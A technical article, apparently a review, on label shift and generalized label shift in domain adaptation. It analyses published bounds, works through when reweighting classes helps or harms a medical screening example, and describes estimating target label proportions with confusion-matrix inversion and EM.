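TV(p(z | y), q(z | y)) ≤ [w_max × source error + target error + √(8D)] / q_min

where w_max is the largest class weight, q_min is the smallest label proportion in the target, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the features of the reweighted source and those of the target. The proof replaces the true labels with the predicted ones. This changes little if the classifier makes few errors. The predictions depend only on Z, so if the overall feature distributions match, the features of each predicted class match too.

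If the source error, the target error and D are all zero, GLS must hold. Tachet des Combes and colleagues combine this with Theorem 3.2 and call the result an equivalence. The equivalence holds only when the source error is zero and the reweighted features match. In that narrow setting, the target error is zero exactly when GLS holds.

With noisy labels, the theorem gives a weak bound. For the sign S, D is zero and the bound for the rule that follows the sign is (1.8 × 0.2 + 0.2) / 0.1 = 5.6, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. With 65 classes, q_min is at most 1/65, so the numerator has to be below about 1.5% for the bound to fall below 1.

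An analyst also can't use the theorem as a check, because the target error appears on its right-hand side. If cats and dogs are equally common, the features can match perfectly, with no source errors, even under the complete swap described earlier. A companion result, Theorem 3.3, excludes such swaps by assuming that each class occupies its own region of Z, the same one in both domains. Under that assumption, matching the reweighted features does imply GLS.

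Luo and Ren interpret Theorem 3.4 as proof that conditional alignment is necessary for an arbitrarily small total error. This overlooks D. Suppose every sick patient has either a faint or a strong sign, and no healthy patient has either. Among the sick, 50% have the strong sign in the source and 90% have it in the target. The rule that calls everyone with a sign sick makes no mistakes in either domain, even though the proportions of faint and strong signs among the sick differ. This is consistent with the theorem because the reweighted features do not match, so D is not zero. Merging the two kinds of sign could restore alignment, but it isn't necessary for accurate classification.

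### The risk on the reweighted source

Luo and Ren's own sufficiency result, their Theorem 2, does include the class weights. It concerns the risk, or expected loss, of a classifier whose loss lies between 0 and M:

|risk on reweighted source − risk on target| ≤ 2M × (label term + conditional term)

The label term is the total variation distance between the reweighted source's label proportions and the target's. The conditional term is the distance between p(z | y) and q(z | y), averaged over the classes. The average can be weighted by either domain's label proportions, and the bound uses the smaller result.

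The label term is zero with the true weights, and the conditional term is zero with conditional alignment. The reweighted source then matches the target, so every classifier has the same risk on both. GLS correction is therefore sufficient in the sense that an analyst can measure the target risk on labelled source data. That risk can still be high, as it would be for a constant representation. The result also covers numerical labels if the loss is bounded.

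Luo and Ren compare this bound with the 2020 one by using the 0-1 loss, so that M = 1, and taking the prediction as Z. The 2020 label term is then never larger than theirs, because it includes the worst-class error as a factor. For the sign rule on the unweighted source, the 2020 bound is 0.16 and Luo and Ren's is 0.8.

The newer bound has the advantage when the change is within classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and in the target the classifier mistakes an extra 10% of one class for another. The 2020 conditional term is 2 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is no use as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. The newer term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, because it averages over classes instead of multiplying the worst change by a factor that grows with their number. With more than two classes, the two terms can be equal if every wrong label becomes more likely by the same amount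 in every class, although Luo and Ren state that the 2020 term is strictly larger.

Using the prediction as Z also makes the newer bound look better than it is. With actual features, the bound counts changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Suppose Z is the full input (S, B) and the classifier uses only the sign. The new scanners alone then make the conditional term 0.5, and even with the true weights the bound allows a difference of 100 percentage points. The 2020 conditional error gap is zero in this case. The class weights aren't an advantage of the newer bound either, because the 2020 theorem holds for any two distributions and an analyst can apply it to the reweighted source too.

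The bound in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* covers two classes without label noise, and classifiers whose output changes with Z at a rate of at most K. It limits the target error by the sum of four terms:

- the source error;
- 2K times the Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other;
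- the disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules for Z;
- 1 + r times the lowest source error of any allowed classifier.

Here r is the largest value of w(y) q(z | y) / p(z | y). Under GLS, r is the largest class weight, and reweighting the source lowers r to its minimum of 1. The paper's abstract states that aligning both the overall and the within-class distributions is "necessary" for good generalization. An upper bound cannot establish necessity, because the actual error may be far below it. Even when the reweighted source and the target are identical, this bound allows the best source classifier a target error three times its source error.

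The 2020 bounds also require both domains to contain the same classes. If a class is missing from the target, q_min is zero and the bound in Theorem 3.4 is infinite. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) adapts the error decomposition to targets that lack some of the source's classes. Its method trains on a sampling distribution with label proportions close to the target's, and its four-term bound compares features only within the shared classes. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends the decomposition to targets that also contain classes absent from the source.

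### Necessity from the chain rule

For necessity, Luo and Ren turn to mutual information. Imagine pooling equal numbers of examples from the reweighted source and the target, and let D now stand for the domain that an example comes from. Four quantities describe how the domains differ:

- I(Y; D), the information that the label carries about the domain, is zero when the label proportions match.
- I(Z; D) is zero under marginal alignment.
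- I(Z; D | Y), the information that Z adds about the domain once the label is known, is zero under conditional alignment.
- I(Y; D | Z) is zero when the posteriors agree, meaning that each label has the same probability given z in both domains.

The chain rule of mutual information connects them. The label and the representation together carry a certain amount of information about the domain, and the total is the same whichever of them comes first:

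I(Y; D) + I(Z; D | Y) = I(Z; D) + I(Y; D | Z)

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, used this identity to compare training criteria. (They call conditional alignment "separation" and agreement of the posteriors "sufficiency", which is not the same as a sufficient representation.) Rearranging it gives

I(Y; D | Z) = I(Z; D | Y) + [I(Y; D) − I(Z; D)]

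If I(Y; D) is at least as large as I(Z; D), the bracket is not negative, so the disagreement between the posteriors, I(Y; D | Z), is at least as large as the disagreement between the class features, I(Z; D | Y). If the posteriors agree perfectly, conditional alignment must therefore hold. This is the core of Theorem 3, which Luo and Ren title "Necessity of GLS correction". The full version replaces I(Y; D | Z) with an integral of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the posteriors, weighting each z by the larger of its densities in the reweighted source and the target. When the two domains have unequal shares, the theorem also multiplies I(Z; D | Y) by a constant.

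If the posteriors differ between the domains, no single set of predicted probabilities can be right in both. Federici and colleagues prove that, when the two domains have equal shares, the excess logarithmic loss of any single set, summed over both domains, is at least 2 × I(Y; D | Z). For the sign S and the unweighted source, this bound is about 0.20 bits.

The table gives the four quantities, in bits, for several cases. In the covariate-shift case, described earlier, the sign's frequency rises from 50% to 80% while its meaning stays the same. The last two rows come from Federici and colleagues, who compared two training environments instead of a source and a target.

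| Case | I(Y; D) | I(Z; D \| Y) | I(Z; D) | I(Y; D \| Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, Z = S, unweighted source | 0.147 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.102 |
| Screening, Z = S, true weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate shift, Z = the sign | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Digits, frequency of digits changes | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Digits, frequency of labels changes | 0.091 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.069 |

### Where the condition fails

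Under covariate shift, the posteriors agree without conditional alignment. In the earlier example, the sign becomes more common among both the sick and the healthy. The theorem doesn't apply, because I(Z; D), at 0.073 bits, exceeds I(Y; D), at 0.024 bits. A classifier trained on the unweighted source would give correct probabilities in the target. Applying the true class weights would make them wrong, raising the predicted chance of sickness for patients with the sign from 80% to 89%.

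The digit experiments show that this matters in practice. The images were handwritten digits in two colours, and the label was 1 for 75% of the digits from 5 to 9 and 25% of the others. Colour also predicted the label in training, but this relation was reversed in the test data, so a good method had to learn to ignore colour. In one version, the digits 0 to 4 made up 60% of one training environment and 20% of the other, while each digit's label probabilities stayed the same. Training the posteriors to agree reduced the test error, but training for conditional alignment failed. In another version, the label proportions differed between environments, while each label kept the same mix of digits. Conditional alignment was the best criterion in this version, and no useful representation could make the posteriors agree.

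By the chain rule, I(Y; D | Z) is at least I(Z; D | Y) exactly when I(Y; D) is at least I(Z; D), so the condition is the core inequality in another form. When the posteriors agree perfectly, the condition holds only if conditional alignment does, so assuming the condition in that case already assumes the conclusion.

Luo and Ren call the condition mild. One of their two arguments is that training makes the features of the two domains more alike, which lowers I(Z; D). But better class weights also lower I(Y; D), which is zero with the true weights. The condition then requires I(Z; D) to be zero too, so the reweighted source's features must already have the same distribution as the target's. When the posteriors also agree, the joint distributions are equal, and conditional alignment follows without the theorem.

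Their other defence is Lemma 1, which proves that the condition holds for any class weights if Z is conditionally aligned. To prove it, they set I(Z; D | Y) to zero in the chain rule, which leaves I(Y; D) = I(Z; D) + I(Y; D | Z), and this is at least I(Z; D). The lemma is correct, but it guarantees the condition only when Z is already aligned, and in that case the theorem is trivial because its lower bound is zero. A necessity theorem has to rule out representations that are not aligned, and the lemma does not show that the condition holds for those.

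Luo and Ren also looked for empirical support on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects in 31 classes. Estimating I(Z; D) is hard for high-dimensional features, so they used the true target labels to track the difference in features within classes instead. It fell substantially during training, and they concluded that the condition is generally reliable. But the difference between the label proportions also fell. The condition compares these two differences, and we cannot tell which was larger just from knowing that the difference within classes was small but nonzero.

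### What the theorem leaves out about weights

Despite its title, Theorem 3 covers only half of GLS correction, because it restricts the representation but not the class weights. Its lower bound, I(Z; D | Y), is zero exactly when p(z | y) = q(z | y) for every class, and reweighting a class does not change the distribution of Z within it.

The odds form of the correction shows that, under conditional alignment, the odds between two classes at a given z agree across the domains only if the ratio of their label proportions does too. In the screening example, both sick and healthy patients can have the sign, so only the true weights make the posteriors agree. The same holds for any number of classes if every two classes share values of Z or are linked by a chain of classes in which each shares values with the next. If no value of Z occurs in more than one class, every posterior is 0 or 1, and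 any positive weights leave it unchanged.

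## When does the correction help, and when is it needless or harmful?

A change in label proportions doesn't always call for a change in the classifier. Dividing both sides of the correction formula by the source probability p(y | z) gives

q(y | z) / p(y | z) = w(y) / Σ w(y′) p(y′ | z)

The denominator is an average of the weights of the classes that can produce z. If those weights are all equal, the ratio is 1 and the correction leaves the probabilities at z unchanged.

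Suppose a digit classifier's features separate every pair of digits except 3s and 5s, and in the target both of these become twice as common while 1s become rarer. The label proportions have changed a lot, but the weights of 3 and 5 are equal, so an analyst could skip the correction and lose nothing.

### When a decision changes

Changed probabilities affect a decision only if a different label becomes the most probable. If label a is the most probable at z in the source, label b overtakes it when

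w(b) / w(a) > p(a | z) / p(b | z)

In the screening example, the source odds are 4:1 in favour of sickness for patients with the sign. With 10% of target patients sick, the weights are 1.8 for the healthy and 0.2 for the sick. Their ratio of 9 exceeds 4, so the better label changes to "healthy". With 30% sick, the weights are 1.4 and 0.6, and their ratio is 2.3, which is less than 4. The chance of sickness given the sign falls from 80% to 63%, but "sick" is still the better label.

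The same comparison gives the cost of not correcting. Let c(z) be the label that the source's Bayes classifier picks. In the target it is right with probability q(c(z) | z), while the best label is right with probability max q(y | z). Averaging the gap over the target gives

loss = Σ q(z) [max q(y | z) − q(c(z) | z)]

where the sum runs over the values of z. With 10% sick, the gap for patients with the sign is 69.2% − 30.8% = 38.5 percentage points. They make up 26% of the target, so the loss is 10 points, which is the difference between the uncorrected error of 20% and the corrected error of 10%.

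| Sick in the target | Chance of sickness with the sign | Chance without it | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 63.2% | 9.7% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% (as in the source) | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 90.3% | 36.8% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 20% | 10% |

Decisions change only if fewer than 20% or more than 80% of target patients are sick. The range in which they stay the same is wide because the sign takes only two values. With the normally distributed measurement used earlier, any shift moves the cut-off and changes the decision for a few patients. Ignoring a small shift adds very little error, because those patients are almost equally likely to be sick or healthy. The correction lowers the error by 8.9 percentage points if 10% of target patients are sick, by 2.0 points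 if 30% are, and by only 0.1 points if 45% are.

### Classes that do not overlap

Luo and Ren treat the extreme case in their Proposition 3, which assumes conditional alignment. If no value of Z can come from more than one class, some classifier makes no mistakes in either domain. Otherwise, every classifier makes some mistakes in both.

Conditional alignment keeps each class's error rate the same on the source and the target. A classifier with no errors on the source distribution therefore has none on the target, whatever the new label proportions are, provided the source contains every target class. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1, so they need no correction either. Zero error on the source distribution is a much stronger condition than zero error on the training examples.

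Luo and Ren take the second half as evidence that conditional alignment is insufficient and that the label proportions need correcting. But using the true class weights doesn't remove the errors. In the screening example, the best possible target error is 10%, because sick and healthy patients can both have the sign. Such overlap allows the weights to help, but they may still not change any decision, as the case with 30% sick shows.

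### Decisions, probabilities and error estimates

A clinic may need accurate probabilities from a classifier as well as labels. When 30% of target patients are sick, the uncorrected model makes the best decisions, but it assigns everyone with the sign an 80% chance of being sick, when the true figure is 63%. Its average prediction over all patients is 42.8%, so a clinic that used these probabilities to plan beds or treatments would overestimate demand by almost half.

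The uncorrected model can also lead to wrong decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose the clinic uses the earlier threshold of 10%, because a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The uncorrected model gives patients without the sign a 20% chance of disease, so the clinic would treat everyone. The corrected chance is 9.7%, just below the threshold, so the clinic would not treat patients without the sign.

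Estimating a classifier's error on the target also requires the new label proportions. The rule that follows the sign is wrong equally often in both classes, so its error is the same on the source and any target. But the rule that cuts the continuous measurement at 1.10 has an error of about 28% on the source and 7.0% on a target where 10% are sick. An analyst who compared the rules on unweighted source data would reject the best one for that target.

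In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured these effects separately on 30 medical image tasks. They tested each network on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest, whereas the development test data was balanced.

- The networks' calibration got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling alone did not fix this. Adding class weights and a constant for each class kept the calibration error close to zero.
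- On the 24 two-class tasks, decisions based on the recalibrated probabilities had an average of 25% lower expected cost than those of the unadjusted networks.
- For the unadjusted networks, accuracy on the new sample differed from accuracy on the development data by up to 18 percentage points.

Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling the classes, so label shift held by construction. They also found that only one of 53 papers using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

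When a model is already poorly calibrated, that may be a bigger problem than the change in label proportions. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied recent models that return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. For Jev, a commercial model of this kind, correcting for new proportions estimated without labels reduced the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. Jev was worst calibrated on these two datasets even before the shift. The correction had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error far more than the correction did.

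### When the shift is really covariate shift

The correction can do serious harm when its assumption is false. In the screening example, suppose the analyst observes only that 26% of target patients have the sign. As calculated earlier, 10% of all target patients are then sick under label shift, but 35.6% are sick under covariate shift.

| | Error if label shift is true | Error if covariate shift is true |
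|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign (no correction) | 20% | 20% |
| Label everyone healthy (label-shift correction) | 10% | 35.6% |

If covariate shift is true, the correction raises the error by 15.6 points and the clinic misses every sick patient. The loss formula gives the same number with the roles reversed, since the correction picks the wrong label for the 26% of patients with the sign and raises the error rate among them by 80% − 20% = 60 points. Because the possible harm is larger than the possible gain of 10 points, an analyst who is sure that one of the two assumptions holds should apply the correction only if label shift has a probability above about 61%.

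More target inputs would not help to decide. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, in general, a classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine q(y | x). In their example, the mixture of two normally distributed classes changes. The same source data and target inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one gets it wrong under the other. They say the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common, a cut-off halfway between them has the same error under both shifts, as does the rule that follows the sign. The conclusion still stands because the errors differ for most other rules.

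The direction of causation is one guide. Here the disease produces the sign, which makes label shift the more plausible assumption.

A few target labels can also settle the matter. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, proposes a test for a correction whose weights the analyst fixed in advance. For each labelled target patient, the analyst divides the corrected probability of the patient's true label by the uncorrected probability, and multiplies the results together. In the screening example, the factors are:

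| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 0.38 | 3.46 |
| Without the sign | 0.14 | 1.22 |

The analyst accepts the correction if the product ever exceeds 20. When the source probabilities are right for the target, as they are under covariate shift, the chance of this is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. If label shift is true and 10% of patients are sick, Choi's approximation gives a waiting time of about 12 labelled patients, which is little labelling to avoid a 15.6-point increase in error.

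The test's guarantee is relative to the source model's probabilities, so a badly calibrated source model can lead to false confirmation. Passing the test shows that the correction predicts better than no correction, but different weights in the same direction might have passed too. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) adds that failing to reach the threshold is inconclusive, because the labels seen so far may carry too little information.

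Changes within classes cause other failures. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested several methods for estimating class proportions. Many coped well with label shift, but all deteriorated markedly when the distributions within classes changed. Even knowing the true proportions may not be enough. *MASH-Bench* (2026), which tests classifiers of mass-shooting risk across data sources, applied the correction with the true target proportions. On one source, the classifiers identified none of the cases in the highest risk category before or after the correction, apparently because the features provided no evidence for the class weights to rescale. On another source, where the features were informative, precision for that category rose from 25% to 37% and recall fell from 34% to 25%.

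### Goals that do not depend on the target's proportions

So far, "better" has meant fewer errors in the target population, where common classes count for more. An analyst may instead care about the average of the per-class error rates, or the highest of them. Under GLS, neither measure depends on the label proportions if the classifier uses only Z. The best such classifier by either measure in the source is therefore also the best by that measure in the target.

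Applying the class weights w(y) would then be a mistake. In the screening example, where 10% of people are sick, labelling everyone healthy raises the average class error from 20% to 50% and the worst-class error from 20% to 100%.

The loss may still need weights if the source is unbalanced, because ordinary training favours the common classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that, with unlimited data, weights inversely proportional to the source frequencies give the lowest average class error, and these weights are the same for every target. To reduce error on the worst class, *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) trains for the least favourable label proportions. This suits an analyst who cannot predict how common each class will be.

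Guarantees that hold within each class also carry over to the target data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers classifiers that return a set of labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time in every class. In a simulation of pure label shift with ten classes, when each class was calibrated separately on source data, the sets contained the true label 89.1% of the time in the worst class. An unsuitable correction, based on the ratio of input frequencies, lowered this to 82.8%.

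### When the weights are noisier than the gain

Even if GLS holds and the goal is to minimize target errors, the analyst still has to estimate the weights. In the continuous example with 45% of target patients sick, the true weights would lower the error from 15.87% to 15.74%. If the analyst estimates that 35% are sick, the cut-off moves too far and the error rises to 16.3%. The correction helps only if the estimate is between about 40% and 50%.

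Even if the analyst knows the source distribution exactly, an estimate based on how many of 100 target patients have a measurement above 0 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With that much error, the correction would help only about half the time and would do harm on average. If 10% were sick, the same noise would matter much less than the correction's gain of almost nine points.

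Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with this by shrinking the estimated weights towards 1:

ŵ(y) = 1 + λ θ̂(y)

Here θ̂(y) is the estimated difference between the class weight and 1, and λ is a number from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Their upper bound on the classifier's excess risk contains the term (1 − λ) × size of the shift + λ × estimation error. Raising λ therefore corrects more of the shift but lets in more estimation error.

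The term is a weighted average of two quantities, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Their simplified rule, which leaves out logarithmic factors, is to correct fully when the number of target examples is at least

1 / [θ² (σ − 1/√n)²]

Here θ is the largest shift the analyst wants to guard against, measured as the length of the vector of differences w(y) − 1. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how well an initial classifier separates the classes, and n is the number of source examples. With a large source and the cut-off at 0 as the initial classifier, the rule requires about 7 target patients for a shift to 10% sick and about 430 for a shift to 45%. These figures are rough, and the analyst has to guess θ, but the number of patients needed grows quickly as the shift gets smaller.

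Weighting also makes training noisier, even when the weights are exactly right, because some source examples count for little. In a balanced source with class weights of 0.2 and 1.8, 100 weighted patients provide about as much precision as 61 unweighted ones.

Noise in the weights also weakens guarantees that depend on them. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) tested sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. With 100 examples from each domain, sets based on the true weights met this target, but sets based on estimated weights contained the true label clearly less often, even though the estimates were right on average.

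### Why loss weights can fade in large networks

Class weights in the loss barely affect the final state of a large network that fits all its training labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the ratios.

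By then, the networks agreed about individual images as well. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. (The comparison is a little generous, since each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine networks.)

The explanation comes from theory about linear classifiers. When a model can separate the training classes perfectly, it can always reduce the loss further by making its outputs more extreme. As the outputs grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. Reweighting the examples doesn't change that widest-margin boundary, which depends on where the examples are. Large networks can usually separate their training data, so Byrd and Lipton expected them to behave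 similarly.

The weights arguably should have no effect here. A photograph of a cat shows a cat however common dogs are, so by the overlap criterion the best decisions don't change. Byrd and Lipton raise this objection, and they repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. An image that looks like a cat then has odds of 19 to 1 of carrying the label "cat", so any weight ratio above 19 in favour of dogs should reverse the decision. The weights still had surprisingly little effect on the networks, which had memorized the flipped labels. Only ratios above 19 test the objection, because the criterion predicts no change below that.

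Some training choices preserve part of the effect:

- Stopping early helps, because the effect fades slowly. When Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to detect paraphrases, the predictions under more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, while practitioners usually train it for three or four.
- L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, keeps the outputs from growing without limit. The size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights, and nobody has a clear rule for choosing that strength.
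- Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also preserved some effect, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
- Removing examples from one class changed the predictions where weighting did not. An analyst with plenty of source data could therefore match the target's proportions by discarding examples.

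Later work supports the main finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of weighting vanished again in the same cat and dog task. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. They also cite work showing that the vector scaling loss, which is designed differently, can overcome the problem.

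Logit adjustment, another proposed remedy, adds a constant for each class to the network's outputs during training. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* uses a version of it, arguing that ordinary loss weights damage the learned features and barely move the decision boundaries. But *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that, for a linear classifier on separable data, training with standard logit adjustment eventually approaches the same widest-margin boundary. The outputs keep growing while the constants stay fixed, so the constants matter less and less. The effect of logit adjustment during training may therefore also depend on when training stops.

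Adjusting the probabilities after training avoids this problem but has a related one. If long training has pushed a patient's predicted log-odds of sickness to 10, subtracting 2.2 to account for the new proportions barely changes the predicted probability. The analyst has to recalibrate the outputs before adjusting them.

### Classes missing from one domain

A class that exists only in the source has a target proportion of zero, so its true class weight is zero and the corrected rule never predicts it. This can prevent many errors. If the disease in the screening example has died out in the target, the uncorrected rule still diagnoses the 20% of healthy patients who have the sign, while the corrected rule makes no mistakes. But if the disease is still present and its weight is wrongly estimated as zero, the corrected rule misses every case, even in patients whose features are typical of the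 disease.

If a class exists only in the target, p(y) is zero, so the weight q(y)/p(y) is undefined and there are no source examples to weight. This violates Tasche's overlap assumption. Ignoring the new class doesn't fix the problem, because its members distort the estimated proportions of the other classes.

Suppose that 10% of target patients have the old disease, 20% have a new one that always produces the sign, and 70% are healthy. The sign then appears in 8% + 20% + 14% = 42% of patients. An analyst who assumes label shift between the two known classes would estimate that 36.7% have the old disease. The corrected model would give patients with the sign a 70% chance of having the old disease, when the true figure is 19%.

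*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* first tries to find the examples of such one-sided classes and exclude them from the alignment. Earlier methods often assume that the distance from these examples to the shared classes is greater than the distance between the two domains' versions of any shared class. The paper argues that this assumption often fails, because one shared class can look very different in the two domains while a one-sided class closely resembles another shared class. It assumes only that the distances are ordered this way within the neighbourhood of each shared class.

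The method uses optimal transport, which matches examples across the domains at the lowest total cost. It rules out matches between examples with different labels, using predicted labels where true ones are missing, and lets poorly matched examples remain partly unmatched. Examples that receive little matched weight are likely to belong to a class the other domain lacks. When the target has new classes, the method labels them all "unknown", so a clinic would learn that a patient's condition is unfamiliar but not which condition it is.

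## How are the new label proportions estimated without labels?

The class weights depend on the target's label proportions, which the analyst has not observed. Under GLS, unlabelled target inputs can be enough to work them out, because the target's features are a mixture of class distributions that also appear in the labelled source:

q(z) = Σ q(y) q(z | y) = Σ q(y) p(z | y) = Σ w(y) p(z, y)

The first equality sums over the classes, the second uses GLS, and the third replaces q(y) with w(y) p(y). The analyst can estimate q(z) from target inputs and p(z, y) from labelled source examples, which leaves only the weights unknown. In the screening example, 26% of target patients have the sign, so the target's sickness rate r must satisfy 26% = r × 80% + (1 − r) × 20%, which gives r = 10%.

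### Solving for the weights with a confusion matrix

A neural network's representation may contain hundreds of numbers, and estimating its full distribution takes a lot of data. But the identity also holds for anything computed from Z, including a classifier's predicted label, which has only as many possible values as there are classes. Lipton and colleagues used this fact to build an estimator for ordinary label shift, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to GLS.

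The analyst first runs a classifier on labelled source examples that played no part in its training, and records its confusion matrix C. Each entry is the share of all source examples with a given predicted label and a given true label. For the rule that follows the sign, C is:

| | Truly sick | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sick | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted healthy | 10% | 40% |

The analyst then runs the same classifier on the target and records how often it predicts each label. These frequencies, μ, are 26% sick and 74% healthy. Adding up the mixture identity over all values of z that lead to the same prediction gives Cw = μ, or

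0.4 w(sick) + 0.1 w(healthy) = 0.26

0.1 w(sick) + 0.4 w(healthy) = 0.74

The solution is w(sick) = 0.2 and w(healthy) = 1.8. Multiplying each weight by its class's source proportion of 50% gives a target with 10% sick and 90% healthy.

C has to be invertible, which means that two different mixtures of the classes never produce the same proportions of predictions. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. With two classes, swapping all its predictions would give the same weights. Lipton and colleagues say that C is invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. That is true with two classes but can fail with four. Suppose the classes form a circle, and the classifier picks the right class 40% of the time, the next one 35%, the opposite one 10% and the previous one 15%. If the first and third classes each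 grow by some amount and the second and fourth each shrink by the same amount, the proportions of predictions don't change. An analyst should therefore check C itself, which takes only source data.

Under GLS, the classifier must also base its predictions on Z alone. Suppose it instead flags patients as sick if they have the sign or were scanned on the new scanner. In the source, it flags 84% of the sick and 36% of the healthy. In the target, where the new scanner is much more common, it flags 77.8% of all patients, and the equations give a sickness rate of 87% instead of the correct 10%.

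Epidemiologists used a forerunner of the confusion-matrix method in 1966 to compare screening tests, which Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Saerens and colleagues already called the method the standard procedure in 2002.

### When the equations amplify noise

With a finite sample, μ and C contain errors, and solving the equations can magnify them. Suppose the sign were much less informative, appearing in 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy. If 10% of target patients were sick, 46% would have the sign. In a sample of 600 patients, the observed rate could easily be 44%, one standard error lower. The equations would then give a sickness rate of −10%, with weights of −0.2 and 2.2. With the original sign, which appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the same two-point error would give an estimate of 6.7%.

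The smallest singular value of C, σ, measures this sensitivity. It is 0.3 for the original sign and 0.05 for the weak one, and it reaches zero when the classifier cannot tell some mixtures of classes apart. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × [‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m]

for n source examples, m target examples and k classes. The weak sign therefore makes the bound 36 times larger. An analyst choosing between classifiers can pick the one with the largest σ, again using only source data. Because the bound also grows with ‖w‖², the squared length of the weight vector, Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when nothing is known about future targets.

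A negative weight is more than an embarrassment, because a network trained with it would try to make as many mistakes as possible on that class. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, and set every weight to 1 if σ is too small. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the best-fitting weights among those that are possible:

minimize ½ ‖μ − Cw‖² subject to w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ w(y) p(y) = 1

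The second condition makes the implied target proportions add up to 100%. Replacing −0.2 with zero and leaving the other weight at 2.2 would make the proportions add up to 110%. For the weak sign, this condition gives weights of 0 and 2 instead. The constraints rule out impossible answers but cannot restore lost information, so the estimate is still that nobody is sick, and a classifier corrected with it would miss every case.

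Estimation can also fail when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, because C then has a row of zeros and no inverse. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted labels often solves this, since even a class that is never the most likely one usually gets some probability. If that fails, the analyst can merge classes and estimate only their combined share.

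### Expectation maximization

Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating the new label proportions from the classifier's probabilities using expectation maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here, the unobserved variables are the target labels.

1. Start with a guess at the target's label proportions, usually those of the source.
2. Calculate class weights from the guess, and use them to correct the probabilities of every target example.
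3. Average the corrected probabilities over the target. These averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the screening example, the guesses and the corrected probabilities they lead to are:

| Rounds completed | Estimated sickness rate | Chance of sickness with the sign | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 68.9% | 12.1% |
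| 2 | 26.9% | 59.5% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 11.9% | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Limit | 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% |

The first round gives the same answer as assuming covariate shift, since it averages uncorrected source probabilities. The estimate improves slowly because the sign leaves a lot of doubt about each patient's label. In one set of experiments on artificial data, where the classes were easier to separate, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds.

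No round lowers the likelihood, the probability that the fitted mixture gives to the observed target inputs. Saerens and colleagues warn that the algorithm might settle on a local maximum. That is more cautious than necessary: with the class distributions fixed, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the proportions, so every local maximum is also a global one. (A class that starts at zero does stay at zero, however.)

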